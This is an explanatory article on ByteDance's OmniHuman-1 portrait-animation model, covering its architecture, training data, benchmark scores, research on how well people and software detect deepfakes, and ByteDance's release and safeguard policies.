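# ByteDance's OmniHuman and the dispute over realistic digital humans

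## What OmniHuman-1 is and how it animates a single picture

OmniHuman-1 is an AI model from ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok. It takes one picture of a person and a sound recording, and produces a video of that person speaking or singing the recording, with lips, head, hands and body moving to match. Lin, Jiang and colleagues described how it works in *OmniHuman-1*, a preprint of 3 February 2025. They presented a later version that October at ICCV, one of the main computer vision conferences, where the organisers marked it as a "highlight".

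A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video, image or sound recording that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. A digital human is a computer-generated figure that looks and behaves like a person, whether or not it is modeled on a real one. A senator's photograph animated to speak words the senator never said is both, while a newsreader with an invented face is only a digital human. OmniHuman-1 produces both kinds of video the same way, from a picture and a recording, and its method does not depend on whether the face belongs to a real person.

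ByteDance offers its video models through Jimeng (its Chinese AI creation app), CapCut (its video editor) and BytePlus (its international cloud business). In February 2025 it did not offer OmniHuman-1 through any of them, though it later sold successors. ByteDance also has a general video generator, Seedance, which is separate from OmniHuman. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Seedance's arrival in CapCut.

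At first, people could see only a page of demonstration clips, which ran from five to 25 seconds according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's AI can animate both real people and cartoon characters*. One showed Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, appearing to sing. Another showed a TED talk that never took place. In a third, Albert Einstein lectures in front of a chalkboard, and TechSpot noticed that his face was almost perfect while his hands twisted in odd directions. A clip of someone holding a wine glass also looked awkward. On the project page, Lin and colleagues state that every clip needed only a single image and an audio recording, apart from those that demonstrate control by video, and that the quality of the result depends heavily on that of the picture. The developers selected the clips themselves, so the clips show what the model can do but give little evidence of how often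 it succeeds.

### The footage that earlier models threw away

A driving signal is the text, audio or sequence of body poses that determines how the person in the video moves. Most earlier models used one main driving signal, which limited what they could learn from.

Speech predicts the shape of the mouth well and facial expression to some degree, but it carries very little information about where the arms are, how the camera moves or when the light changes. Training a network to predict all of this from sound alone is difficult, so developers of audio-driven models cropped their footage around the speaker and removed clips in which the lips did not match the soundtrack closely enough. Developers of pose-driven models filtered just as strictly, and most of the resulting systems could handle only full-body pictures taken from the front against a static background.

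This cleaning left small datasets, generally under a thousand hours. *CyberHost* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier ByteDance model that animates the upper body from speech, used 200 hours of internet footage.

For OmniHuman-1, the team began with 18,700 hours of footage of people that had passed ordinary filters for image quality, aesthetics and amount of motion. Only 13% of it, about 2,430 hours, also met the criteria for lip synchronisation and visible poses. The old approach could not have used the remaining 16,270 hours or so. But a clip of a speaker turning away from the camera still shows how a person turns, and a written caption describes it well enough to train on. Omni-conditions training therefore trains one model on several driving signals, so that footage unfit for one signal can still be used for another.

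Lin and colleagues do not name the sources of the footage. PetaPixel, in *ByteDance's Deepfake Tool Creates Convincing Videos From One Photo* (2025), repeats TechCrunch's phrase "undisclosed sources" and adds its own guess that they include copyrighted video.

### From one picture to a moving person

OmniHuman-1 is a modified version of Seaweed, a ByteDance model that generates video from text. *Seaweed-7B* (2025), the technical report on a version with seven billion parameters, lists OmniHuman-1 among Seaweed's applications. That version was trained on about 100 million clips averaging eight seconds, or roughly 220,000 hours of video. If OmniHuman-1 started from this version or a similar one, it had learned much of what it can draw (cloth, light, rooms, the general look of a moving body) before it was trained on the 18,700 hours of human footage.

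Seaweed is a diffusion transformer, a neural network that makes video by removing noise step by step and uses the same transformer architecture as large language models. It works on video compressed by a separate network, called a variational autoencoder, rather than directly on pixels. One of Seaweed's autoencoders shrinks a clip fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width. It keeps 16 numbers at each remaining point, compared with three for each pixel, so the total amount of data falls by a factor of (3 × 4 × 8 × 8) / 16 = 48.

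OmniHuman-1's training objective is flow matching. In its common form, the training program takes a compressed clip z₀ and blends it with random noise ε:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives the blend zₜ and must predict ε − z₀, the direction from the clean clip to the noise. To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction until it reaches a clean clip, which the autoencoder expands into pixels.

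Outlook Business' *OmniHuman-1* wrongly calls the model a "multi-stream GAN". A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an older design in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Lin and colleagues mention GANs only when they review earlier work.

Without inputs to guide it, a diffusion transformer would generate an arbitrary video. Four inputs constrain the output, and each enters the network in a different way.

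The reference picture supplies the person's appearance and the background. Earlier systems such as CyberHost ran the picture through a second copy of the whole network, which requires more computing resources as models grow. OmniHuman-1 uses a single network for both the picture and the video. The autoencoder compresses the picture, the system cuts the result into small units called tokens, and these go into the network together with the tokens of the noisy video. Self-attention, the operation by which a transformer relates the parts of its input to each other, then lets every video token use information from every picture token. Each token normally carries a code for its position in time, height and width. Lin and colleagues set the time part to zero for the picture's tokens, which lets the network distinguish the still picture from the frames it has to generate without adding parameters.

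OmniHuman-1 first passes the audio through wav2vec, an existing speech model that converts sound into numerical features. It joins the features for each frame to those of neighbouring moments, since the shape of a mouth depends on the sounds just before and after. The combined features enter every block of the network through cross-attention, which lets the video tokens use information from the audio tokens.

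OmniHuman-1 takes poses as a sequence of heatmaps that mark where the joints are. A small encoder turns the heatmaps into features, which the system stacks directly onto the noisy video so that an elbow in the heatmap lines up with the same spot in the frame. Text enters the model the same way it did in Seaweed.

When a user supplies only a picture and a recording, the pose input stays off. Adding poses lets the user specify particular movements, for instance by copying them from another video. A standard technique called classifier-free guidance adjusts how strongly the model follows audio and text. The system computes its prediction with and without the signal and exaggerates the difference. Lin and colleagues found that strong guidance gave the people in the videos pronounced wrinkles and weak guidance spoiled their lip movements, so they started with strong guidance and reduced it as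 the model removed noise.

Memory limits how much video the system can make at once, so it builds long videos in segments. The last five frames of each segment become an input to the next, which keeps the movement continuous and the face consistent.

### Training from weak signals to strong

Lin and colleagues rank the signals by how tightly they determine motion. Text is the weakest: "a woman gives a talk" fits countless movements. Audio fixes the lips and the rhythm of the gestures. A pose sequence fixes nearly everything. (One sentence in the preprint gives the ranking the other way round, which looks like a slip, since the whole training scheme runs from text to pose.)

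After Seaweed's own pretraining, training goes through three stages:

1. The model learns from text and reference pictures only. All the footage that failed the lip and pose checks can take part.
2. Audio joins in.
3. Poses join in, and all the signals are in use.

This order follows two principles. First, a task with a strong signal can also use the data of tasks with weaker signals, which returns the rejected 87% to training. Second, the stronger a signal is, the smaller its share of the training should be. If a training clip comes with both speech and a pose sequence, the poses already show where the hands go, so the network can reduce its error without learning how speech relates to gesture. Someone who later supplies only a voice recording would then get poor gestures. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues halve the training ratio at each step from text to reference picture to audio to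 pose.

In a blind test by ByteDance's researchers, 20 people compared 50 samples from three versions of the model, whose audio training ratios were 10%, 50% and 100%. The 100% version saw only footage clean enough for audio and pose, as in the older approach. The 50% version won 69.57% of the overall choices, against 11.59% for the 10% version. The 100% version did better than the 10% version on lip-sync accuracy, by 30.43% to 11.59%, but worse on keeping the person's identity consistent, by 11.59% to 28.84%. Clean speech footage therefore seems to improve lip-sync, while messier footage seems to help preserve the person's identity. The panel was small, but the test is the most direct evidence for omni-conditions training because it changes the training mix within one model.

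### Scores against other models

To test OmniHuman-1 on close-up portraits, Lin and colleagues drew 100 videos from public datasets, including CelebV-HQ, which has varied scenes, and RAVDESS, which has indoor recordings of speech and song. They compared it with six other audio-driven models, and it came first on nine of ten scores. The exception was its FVD score on CelebV-HQ, which was 46.393 against 42.125 for Hallo-3. FVD measures how far generated videos are statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Some of the wins were tiny, such as on RAVDESS, where OmniHuman-1 had an FID, the equivalent measure for single frames, of 16.970 against 17.017 for Loopy, another ByteDance model.

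ByteDance's researchers tested OmniHuman-1 on upper-body video using CyberHost's test set of 269 videos of 119 people. They compared it with CyberHost, DiffTED, and a pairing of two systems, one that turns speech into poses and another that turns poses into video. OmniHuman-1 scored best on every measure, and CyberHost came second on most.

| Measure | What it gauges | CyberHost | OmniHuman-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
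| Sync-C | confidence that lips match the sound (higher is better) | 6.627 | 7.443 |
| HKV | how much the hands move (higher means more movement) | 24.733 | 47.561 |
| HKC | how confidently software recognises the hands (higher is better) | 0.884 | 0.898 |
| IQA | image quality as scored by an AI model (higher is better) | 3.990 | 4.142 |
| ASE | aesthetics as scored by an AI model (higher is better) | 2.884 | 3.024 |
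| FID | statistical distance from real frames (lower is better) | 32.972 | 31.641 |
| FVD | statistical distance from real videos (lower is better) | 28.003 | 27.031 |

OmniHuman-1's hand-motion score, HKV, is nearly double CyberHost's, which fits the impression of free gesturing in the demonstrations. But HKV measures only how widely hand positions vary within a clip, so hands that jitter or lose their shape also score high. When Lin and colleagues removed a component that keeps hands sharp from CyberHost, HKV rose from 24.73 to 33.00 while HKC fell from 0.884 to 0.849. They called such HKV readings artificially high. OmniHuman-1's HKC is reported as slightly higher than CyberHost's, which would be evidence against that explanation here, but the figure is uncertain. *OmniHuman-1.5* (2025), ByteDance's paper on the next version, repeats the other scores but appears to give OmniHuman-1's HKC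 as 0.817, which is lower than CyberHost's.

Lip-sync confidence (Sync-C) has a similar weakness. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), a paper on a competing system, warns that Sync-C often departs from human judgement because models can raise it by exaggerating lip movements. A gain from 6.627 to 7.443 is probably a real improvement in timing, but it is unclear how much of it a viewer would notice.

CyberHost used an older type of network and 200 hours of footage. OmniHuman-1 was built on a much stronger video model and used far more data, so comparing the two systems doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gains.

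The paper's 20 raters saw only OmniHuman-1's output, so the paper has no human comparison with other systems. Competitors later published such comparisons. *Kling-Avatar* (2025) reports one in which its own model beat OmniHuman-1 on all dimensions. By late 2026, ByteDance was ahead again in at least one competitor's comparison, in the *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026), where raters ranked OmniHuman-2.0 first of six systems.

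Lin and colleagues did not test whether people or deepfake detectors could tell the generated clips from real ones. They also did not study how someone might misuse the model, for example by animating a stranger's photograph with a cloned voice. TechSpot's description of the videos as "almost indistinguishable from reality to the average person" was a journalist's impression of clips that ByteDance had picked.

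## The case for alarm: impersonation, fraud and videos that viewers cannot judge

The demonstration clips drew attention within days. On 5 February 2025 PetaPixel wrote that one clip, of a person speaking French, might raise suspicion on close inspection but could well fool someone caught unaware. ABC News followed two days later with a 50-second video item, *ByteDance unveils AI that brings photos to life* (2025). Some of the coverage was simply admiring, such as Tom's Guide's *TikTok parent company just launched stunning AI video generator*, which ranked ByteDance's new video models with the best in the world.

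Samantha Wolfe, an adjunct professor at New York University, told Forbes that the technology was fascinating but that false statements from "pretend versions of business leaders or political leaders" could have "a huge influence on a business, or a huge influence on a country". Miliani reprints these remarks in *ByteDance Introduces OmniHuman-1*. TechStory reports that Henry Ajder, an AI researcher, considered OmniHuman-1 one of the most advanced deepfake technologies to date and warned that people could use such tools for political disinformation and fraud. It paraphrases Ajder and does not say where he made the comment.

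Those who give these warnings argue that an impersonator needs only one public photograph of the victim, since voice cloning can supply the recording. They say viewers lose the signs they once relied on to recognise a fake, because the model moves the hands and body as well as the face. They also argue that each further attempt costs very little because software does all the work.

### A photograph and a cloned voice

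Hardly anyone disputes that one photograph is enough to imitate a person's appearance. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who co-founded a company that develops deepfake detection, said in WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* that anybody can take someone's likeness with a single image and a few seconds of their voice. The victim need not be famous. Marketplace's *What if your deepfake was circulating halfway across the world in China?* (2024) describes an account on the Chinese video app Kuaishou whose presenter was a deepfake of Andrea Gabor, a journalism professor in the United States. That case came months before the OmniHuman-1 preprint, so the danger already existed.

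OmniHuman-1 does not produce speech, so an impersonator has to get the voice from another tool. *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual collection of deepfakes with sound, gives some evidence that synthetic voices do not make fake videos noticeably easier to catch. Its human raters judged 47.5% of the clips from AvatarForcing, a portrait animator, to be real, compared with 87.6% of genuine clips. When AvatarForcing animated a face to real speech, raters judged 43.5% of the clips real. With synthetic speech, the figure ranged from 38.2% to 60.9%, depending on the speech generator. Each of these groups had only 23 to 33 clips, too few to rank the generators reliably.

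### How well people recognise generated speakers

The claim about lost signs of fakery is harder to test. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing it in *DF26*. They collected 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience, and made 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent video generators. Then they asked volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to label clips as real or fake. Each session had 30 muted five-second clips, half of them fake, drawn equally from DF26 and two collections made with earlier deepfake tools. The researchers estimate that about 118 people took part, since they did not record identities.

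The participants caught 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the other two collections. They recognised 76.0% of the real DF26 clips as real.

Shykula and colleagues understate the participants' performance when they call 52.6% "near chance". The participants labelled 52.6% of the fake clips as fake, but only 24.0% of the real ones. If they had seen no difference between real and fake, the two rates would have been about the same, so they could tell them apart to some extent. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, they would be right (76.0 + 52.6) / 2 = 64.3% of the time.

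The study did not include OmniHuman, but the results for individual tools show which kinds of fake are hard to spot:

| Tool | How it makes the fake | Fakes that viewers caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOAT | animates a portrait from a recording | 88.0% |
| SadTalker | animates a portrait from a recording | 80.3% |
| MEMO | animates a portrait from a recording | 70.5% |
| LatentSync | redraws the mouth in existing footage | 45.3% |
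| InSwapper | puts a new face into existing footage | 43.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | generates the whole scene from one picture | 46.0% |
| Wan 2.2 | generates the whole scene from one picture | 33.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | generates the whole scene from one picture | 25.2% |

FLOAT, SadTalker and MEMO do the same job as OmniHuman-1, and viewers usually caught their fakes. But OmniHuman-1, like the last three tools in the table, is built on a general video model, and viewers usually missed the fakes from those three. They caught 27 LTX 2.3 fakes in 107 answers, about the 24% expected if they saw no difference. These results support the alarmed position, with some reservations. The comparison between tools is rough because the three collections use different people and footage. The clips were also muted and lasted five seconds, so viewers could not check lips against sound or wait for a hand to go wrong.

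Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, goes further. He says in the university's *Prof. Siwei Lyu on the Future of Deepfakes* that AI-made faces, voices and full-body performances are often indistinguishable from real people even to trained observers. The DF26 results fit his claim for LTX 2.3, but viewers caught about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, which worked from text alone.

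Studies of other kinds of video give similar figures. In a study by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) in *Synthetic Realities*, 87 people watched 18 real and 18 generated clips of historical, film and nature scenes and were right 60% of the time. Reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), who could also answer "uncertain", correctly identified 60.3% of generated crisis videos and 71.9% of real ones.

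All these participants knew they had to judge whether a video was real. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) points out that people scrolling through a feed get no such warning. The platform, the apparent source and the request that comes with a video can also affect whether they believe it. People therefore probably do worse outside the laboratory, at least with clips that fit what they expect. According to WBUR, Fox News at first covered some AI-generated videos about food stamps as if they were real. But context can also protect people. An employee may refuse a strange payment request however good the video looks.

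### What an attempt costs

The work behind DF26 gives a rough idea of what such videos cost to make. On a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, a five-second clip took about 33 minutes with Wan 2.2, 12 minutes with HunyuanVideo 1.5 and three minutes with LTX 2.3. Assuming the chip rents for $3 an hour, LTX 2.3 makes a clip for 15 cents and a minute of video for $1.80. Viewers also found clips from LTX 2.3, the fastest of the three models, the hardest to identify as fake.

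Using these models takes some skill, but consumer apps have mostly removed that obstacle too. Ben Colman of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection software, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that ordinary people had no access to high-quality AI video a few months earlier, but "now it's everywhere." By October 2026 ByteDance was selling OmniHuman 2.0, which makes videos of up to 300 seconds from one image and a recording, according to Webrazzi's *ByteDance, tek görselden 5 dakikaya kadar video üreten OmniHuman 2.0'ı kullanıma sundu* (2026).

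One experiment gives some evidence of how many videos strangers will make of a person when the tool is free. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider correspondent, let anyone on OpenAI's free Sora app use her likeness. She told WBUR that strangers made around a hundred videos of her, some of them fetish content.

The clip is only part of a fraudster's expenses, which also include finding victims, keeping up a story and moving the money. Someone trying to steal millions from a company would have paid thousands of dollars for a good fake, so a price of $1.80 changes little. The low price matters more for scams that target many people for small sums, and for harassment, where there may be no profit to cover the cost.

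### Whether software can catch what people miss

Shykula and colleagues also ran nine automatic detectors on DF26. All nine had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. The detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on Celeb-DF++, one of the two comparison collections, but between 44.0% and 69.7% on DF26. One scored 13.6% on clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, which means it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

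Much of this failure comes from old training data. Shykula and colleagues retrained one of the better detectors on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5, and its score on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, although the training data included no Veo clips. Its score on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70%. Training on LTX 2.3 instead made the detector slightly worse on average. The task is close to solved when a detector is trained on clips from the same generator it is tested on. The best such results in *HumanForge* (2026) include an average accuracy of 99.78% across 16 generators.

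So detection depends heavily on getting samples from new generators early. In February 2025 outsiders could not run OmniHuman-1. This kept it from fraudsters, but it also left detector developers with only ByteDance's demonstration clips to learn from.

A platform also has to keep false alarms rare. If it screens a million genuine videos a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 10,000 of them, and a rate of 0.1% flags 1,000. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025) tested leading detectors on generated talking heads at the 0.1% rate, and the share of fakes they caught dropped sharply.

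People and software make different mistakes. Viewers caught only about a quarter of the LTX 2.3 clips made from a picture, yet these were among the easier ones for several detectors, which scored around 80%. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites research in which combining human and machine judgements improved accuracy, although a wrong verdict from the software could also lead people to abandon a correct answer.

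### The sceptics' reply

None of this shows that OmniHuman made matters worse, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. People were already using deepfakes to commit fraud when the Carnegie Endowment (2020) warned about it. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. In its report on OmniHuman-1, TechSpot mentioned a woman who had sent $850,000 to a scammer who used AI to pose as Brad Pitt. It also put the previous year's losses to financial scams in the billions, but did not say how much involved deepfakes.

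Political actors have also used such tools. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* describes how a pro-Chinese influence operation used a commercial AI service to create presenters for an invented outlet, Wolf News. Within weeks, others had used the same tools for videos aimed at Burkina Faso.

The DF26 figures also support the sceptics here. Viewers caught fewer than half of the fakes from InSwapper and LatentSync, which both came out before OmniHuman-1. Face-swapping is also the more obvious choice for live calls. Farid used it to turn into OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the middle of a Zoom call with a WBUR producer. OmniHuman-1 works from a finished recording, so a scammer cannot use it to answer a victim's unexpected questions during a call.

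Farid says a video does not have to be very good when it fits a story people already want to believe. If crude fakes and cloned voices are enough to deceive people, better gestures add little.

ByteDance chose the clips that caused the alarm. An ordinary user might have to throw away many failures, like the Einstein with twisted hands, to get one result as good as the TED talk.

A fraudster can choose clips too, which weakens this last objection. If only one clip in five is convincing, a fraudster needs five attempts on average to get a good one, which raises the cost of a five-second clip from 15 cents to 75 cents at the prices above. A low success rate would matter for a live service or a business that makes thousands of videos, but it does little to protect the victim of a single fake.

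Older tools that swap a face or redraw a mouth need existing footage of the victim or of someone with a similar build. Portrait-animation tools did without footage, but viewers caught most of their fakes. The newer models seem to combine the convenience of portrait animation with the realism of altered footage. This matters most for private people, who may have a photograph online but no video.

The success of crude fakes is poor evidence that better video would make no difference to fraud, because the known victims are the people whom crude fakes convinced. Nobody counts the people who noticed something odd and hung up, some of whom might have believed a better fake. Finding out how many would require data on failed attempts.

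### Why no known case leads back to OmniHuman

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced a fraud or political fake to OmniHuman, though a little-noticed case may exist. ByteDance had not released the model in early 2025, so the lack of cases from then is unsurprising. The lack of cases since it began selling successors is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem, because investigators often cannot tell which generator made a clip.

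NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) describes a TikTok video in which a realistic speaker repeated, word for word, a conspiracy video that another account had posted days earlier. The copy got more than 200,000 views. Two forensic experts concluded that the speaker's face and voice appeared to be AI-made. Identifying the software used is a separate and harder task, because the face, voice and editing may come from three different products, and uploading or screen-recording a video can strip out the data that would identify its source. The victim of a scam may also never have saved the video.

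Viewers cannot rely on visible watermarks either. Shykula and colleagues bought clips from four commercial generators through a reseller and made sure that none carried one. Avatar services like the one used for Wolf News offer the same stock presenters to many customers, so a familiar face can help viewers identify the product, but a clip made from the victim's own photograph lacks that clue.

Sometimes the source of a face is unclear. Jiang (2026), in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns*, reports a dispute over a video character who strongly resembles the Chinese actor Peng Yuchang. Blending software mixes the features of several faces into a new one, so there may be no single source image for Peng's studio to identify.

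The company that runs a generator is often better able to trace a clip. OpenAI told WBUR that it has internal systems to determine whether a video came from its service. A company with such systems could settle whether its model made a disputed clip, but investigators and victims would need its cooperation.

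## ByteDance's position: withhold the model first, then sell it with restrictions

A company that runs a model on its own servers can decide who uses it, refuse certain pictures, mark every video and record who made each one. In February 2025 ByteDance used that control to withhold OmniHuman-1 from everyone outside the company. Within about five months, its cloud business was documenting the model as a product.

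On the project page, Lin and colleagues wrote, "Currently, we do not offer services/downloads anywhere". They added that the project had no social media accounts, told readers to "be cautious of fraudulent information" and promised news of future developments. In context, the warning seems to be about people falsely claiming to offer OmniHuman, not about deepfake fraud.

ByteDance's developers said under the heading "Ethics Concerns" that the pictures and recordings in the demonstrations came from public sources or other models, and offered to delete any that caused concern. They did not claim to have asked the people shown for permission beforehand.

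The developers did not give misuse as their reason for withholding the model. The preprint by Lin and colleagues also has no section on misuse between its conclusion and acknowledgements, so it is a mistake to cite OmniHuman-1 as a model that ByteDance declared too dangerous to release. The developers may have worried about misuse privately, but an unfinished product or high running costs would explain the decision just as well.

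Imitations appeared in the absence of an official product. One unofficial site copied the text by Lin and colleagues, including the warning about fraudulent information, and added an FAQ stating that OmniHuman was not available. The copy did no obvious harm, but it looked official enough to confuse people. Some early press coverage described OmniHuman as an app that would soon reach Android, iOS, Windows and Mac, although the developers had announced no app.

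### From research page to paid product

The earliest sign of a product is in the programming documentation of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business in China. By July 2025, the menu of its *接口文档* (2025) listed OmniHuman with two steps, "subject recognition" and then video generation. The first step probably checks that the picture contains a usable figure, not who the person is. The menu also lists similar tools for animating a picture from a recording and for changing the lips in an existing video.

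Yet a copy of the project page stored on 31 October 2025, at least three months later, still stated that no service existed. The researchers may never have updated the page, but anyone who relied on it that autumn would have wrongly believed that the model was still being withheld.

Customers outside China could also use the model through Replicate, a service that runs AI models for paying customers. Its page there, *bytedance/omni-human*, showed about 145,400 runs by December 2025. The page's text comes almost entirely from the project page but omits the sentence denying that any service was offered. It keeps the offer to delete demonstration material, although customers now supply the pictures. The page mentions no consent check or watermark, though ByteDance or Replicate may still apply them.

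The August 2025 paper on the next version, *OmniHuman-1.5*, is the first in the series to discuss misuse. In this version, two language models study the picture and the recording and plan what the person should do before the video model draws it. It can also animate several people in one picture. The developers describe themselves as "acutely aware of the potential for misuse" and recommend three safeguards:

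1. prominent visible watermarks on all output;
2. filters that reject malicious requests and review the finished videos;
3. invisible watermarks that help to trace a video to its source.

The researchers do not recommend checking that the person in the picture has consented, and their recommendations are not conditions of sale.

BytePlus supplies OmniHuman-1.5 to other companies, which resell it. *ByteDance*, a guide for programmers from the photo-editing company Picsart, explains how to generate a video from a portrait and a recording with one typed command. ElevenLabs, a company known for synthetic voices, offers OmniHuman-1.5 in its creative suite alongside image and audio models, so an impersonator no longer needs a separate tool for the voice. The slogan on *OmniHuman 1.5 API*, a sales page from the reseller EvoLink, begins "Turn any face and voice into a film-grade talking avatar".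 EvoLink charges from $0.167 a second and accepts recordings of up to 35 seconds, so the longest clip costs about $5.85 at that rate.

OmniHuman 2.0 followed on 15 October 2026. Its limit is 300 seconds, more than eight times EvoLink's limit for the previous version. Webrazzi reports that its characters can also interact with their surroundings.

### What happened with Seedance 2.0

The best evidence of how ByteDance restricts videos of real people comes from Seedance, its general video generator. Seedance 2.0 entered open testing on Jimeng on 7 February 2026. On 9 February, Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese technology outlet MediaStorm, posted a video about what the model had made from a single photograph of him. According to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, the model had recreated his voice, his office and a view of him from behind. TechNode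 reports that he had supplied no voice sample. Pan called the results "terrifying".

A photograph of someone's face contains little information about their voice and none about their office. Pan is a popular video creator, so the model had most likely been trained on his videos and recognised him. If so, it would not normally reproduce a stranger's voice from a photograph, but it made voice cloning unnecessary for well-known people.

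Jimeng's operators announced "urgent changes" the same day and said they would no longer accept "real-human-like photos or videos" as references. TechNode reports that Jimeng and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot app, began to require users to record their own face and voice before creating an avatar. Sixth Tone describes the new rules slightly differently, as a block on celebrity faces and an identity check for users who want to appear in their own videos.

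A briefing published the next day, Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026), interpreted the change as "preemptive risk control". It said ByteDance had not explained the change, although the operators had said they wanted to keep the creative environment healthy and sustainable. That reason was too vague to show which risk worried them. Sha Lei, a professor of artificial intelligence at Beihang University in Beijing, defended the limits as necessary when technology advances quickly.

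A second dispute soon followed, with Hollywood. An AI-generated clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral, and Disney and Paramount Skydance sent ByteDance letters demanding that it stop infringing their rights. By 16 February the company had promised new safeguards against celebrity deepfakes and copyrighted characters, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026).

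The earlier limits on uploads could not have solved this problem, because a model that learned a famous face in training may reproduce it when a user types a name or description, with no photograph to block. The company also has to filter prompts and check the output.

In late March ByteDance began the international release through CapCut, which reports more than 400 million monthly users. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a block on uploaded pictures and videos that contain a real person's face, and a filter for copyrighted characters. ByteDance hired an outside firm to try to break these protections before the launch. At first only paying users in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam could use the model.

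Every video also carries three kinds of marks. The first is a visible watermark, which someone can crop out or cover. The second is a set of C2PA Content Credentials, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, which disappears if someone records the screen. The third is an invisible watermark, which ByteDance says will identify a video even after people alter it or share it elsewhere. This watermark matters most against a determined impersonator, but The Next Web reports no test of how well it survives.

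The Next Web reported that testers could still get past the filters with inventive prompts and generate "likeness-adjacent" characters, which evoke a real person without quite reproducing them. This matters to an actor whose screen persona is worth money, though such characters may be of little use to a fraudster who needs an exact copy of someone's boss.

ByteDance launched the next version, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July 2026. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), users can supply up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips for one video. In August, PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reported a test in which the model blocked deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt as well as other Hollywood material. This suggests that the filters improved within six months. But a deepfake of Cruise and Pitt had caused the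 scandal, so blocking them was an easy test, and it gives little indication of how the filters would handle a photograph of a private person.

### The case for keeping control

Pan's experience is the strongest argument for ByteDance's approach. He published his video on a Monday, and Jimeng announced new rules the same day. If ByteDance had released the model for download, anyone with a copy could have kept making such videos, and later improvements to the filters would not have reached those copies.

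Hosting the model also makes it easier to hold people responsible, since paying customers leave account and payment records. Starting with paying users in seven countries limits the damage while the company learns which filters fail.

ByteDance has a further advantage because it owns the generator, the editing app and TikTok, where many of the videos end up. The Next Web points out that ByteDance could therefore enforce its rules both when a video is made and when it is distributed. It has less influence once a video leaves its own apps. On 13 February 2026, the rival Chinese platform Xiaohongshu announced that it would limit the reach of unlabelled AI posts after users complained about videos impersonating public figures (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*).

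Selling the model with restrictions may be safer in some respects than withholding it completely, as ByteDance did in February 2025, which left developers of detectors with little to train on. Researchers can use a paid service to collect samples and look for weaknesses, if its terms allow that.

ByteDance responded quickly, but Pan had found the problem within three days of public testing, so the company had either missed it or decided to launch anyway. Pan also had an audience of millions, and a private person who discovered the same thing might have waited much longer for a reply.

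### Faces that the product needs

Seedance can block all real faces and still make films about invented characters, but the same block would defeat much of the purpose of OmniHuman, which customers buy to make a particular person talk. The reseller Atlas Cloud accepts only human portraits for its OmniHuman service and recommends clear, well-lit, front-facing pictures, which a block on real faces should also catch most easily.

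If ByteDance allowed only invented faces, its filter would have to distinguish photographs from realistic generated portraits. An impersonator could try to defeat the filter by first running the victim's photograph through an image generator.

A consent check suits the product better. Jimeng and Doubao require a live recording, which shows that the user is the person in the picture, at least if the check can resist live face swaps like the one Farid demonstrated on a Zoom call. This works well for a teacher who wants a digital double, but not for an advertising agency that has hired an actor or a family that wants to animate a dead grandparent. A picture of several people is harder still, since each of them would have to take part. For these cases a company needs signed permissions and staff to review them, which costs far more than an automatic filter.

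### Resellers and rivals

The restrictions also depend on where a customer buys the model. In *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, DeepLearning.AI lists the real-face block as a feature "via CapCut". The same article names BytePlus, Volcano Engine and outside companies such as Higgsfield as other sellers of Seedance 2.0. Venice, another reseller, accepts real faces under different rules:

| Where customers use Seedance 2.0 | Rule for real faces | How the service establishes consent |
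| --- | --- | --- |
| Jimeng | refuses them, apart from the user's own | the user records their face and voice |
| CapCut | refuses them | it does not need to, if the filter works |
| Venice | accepts them, apart from recognisable public figures | the customer declares that there is consent |

When Venice's software detects a face in an uploaded picture or video, it asks the customer for a one-time declaration before processing the file. Venice says the provider, presumably ByteDance, requires this, so ByteDance seems to impose some conditions on companies that resell its model. Even with the declaration, Venice rejects recognisable public figures, and minors combined with a sexual prompt. Text-only requests skip the consent step.

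The declaration creates a record and gives Venice grounds to act against a customer who lied. It does not involve the person in the picture, who may never hear of the video, and it is unlikely to deter someone planning a fraud.

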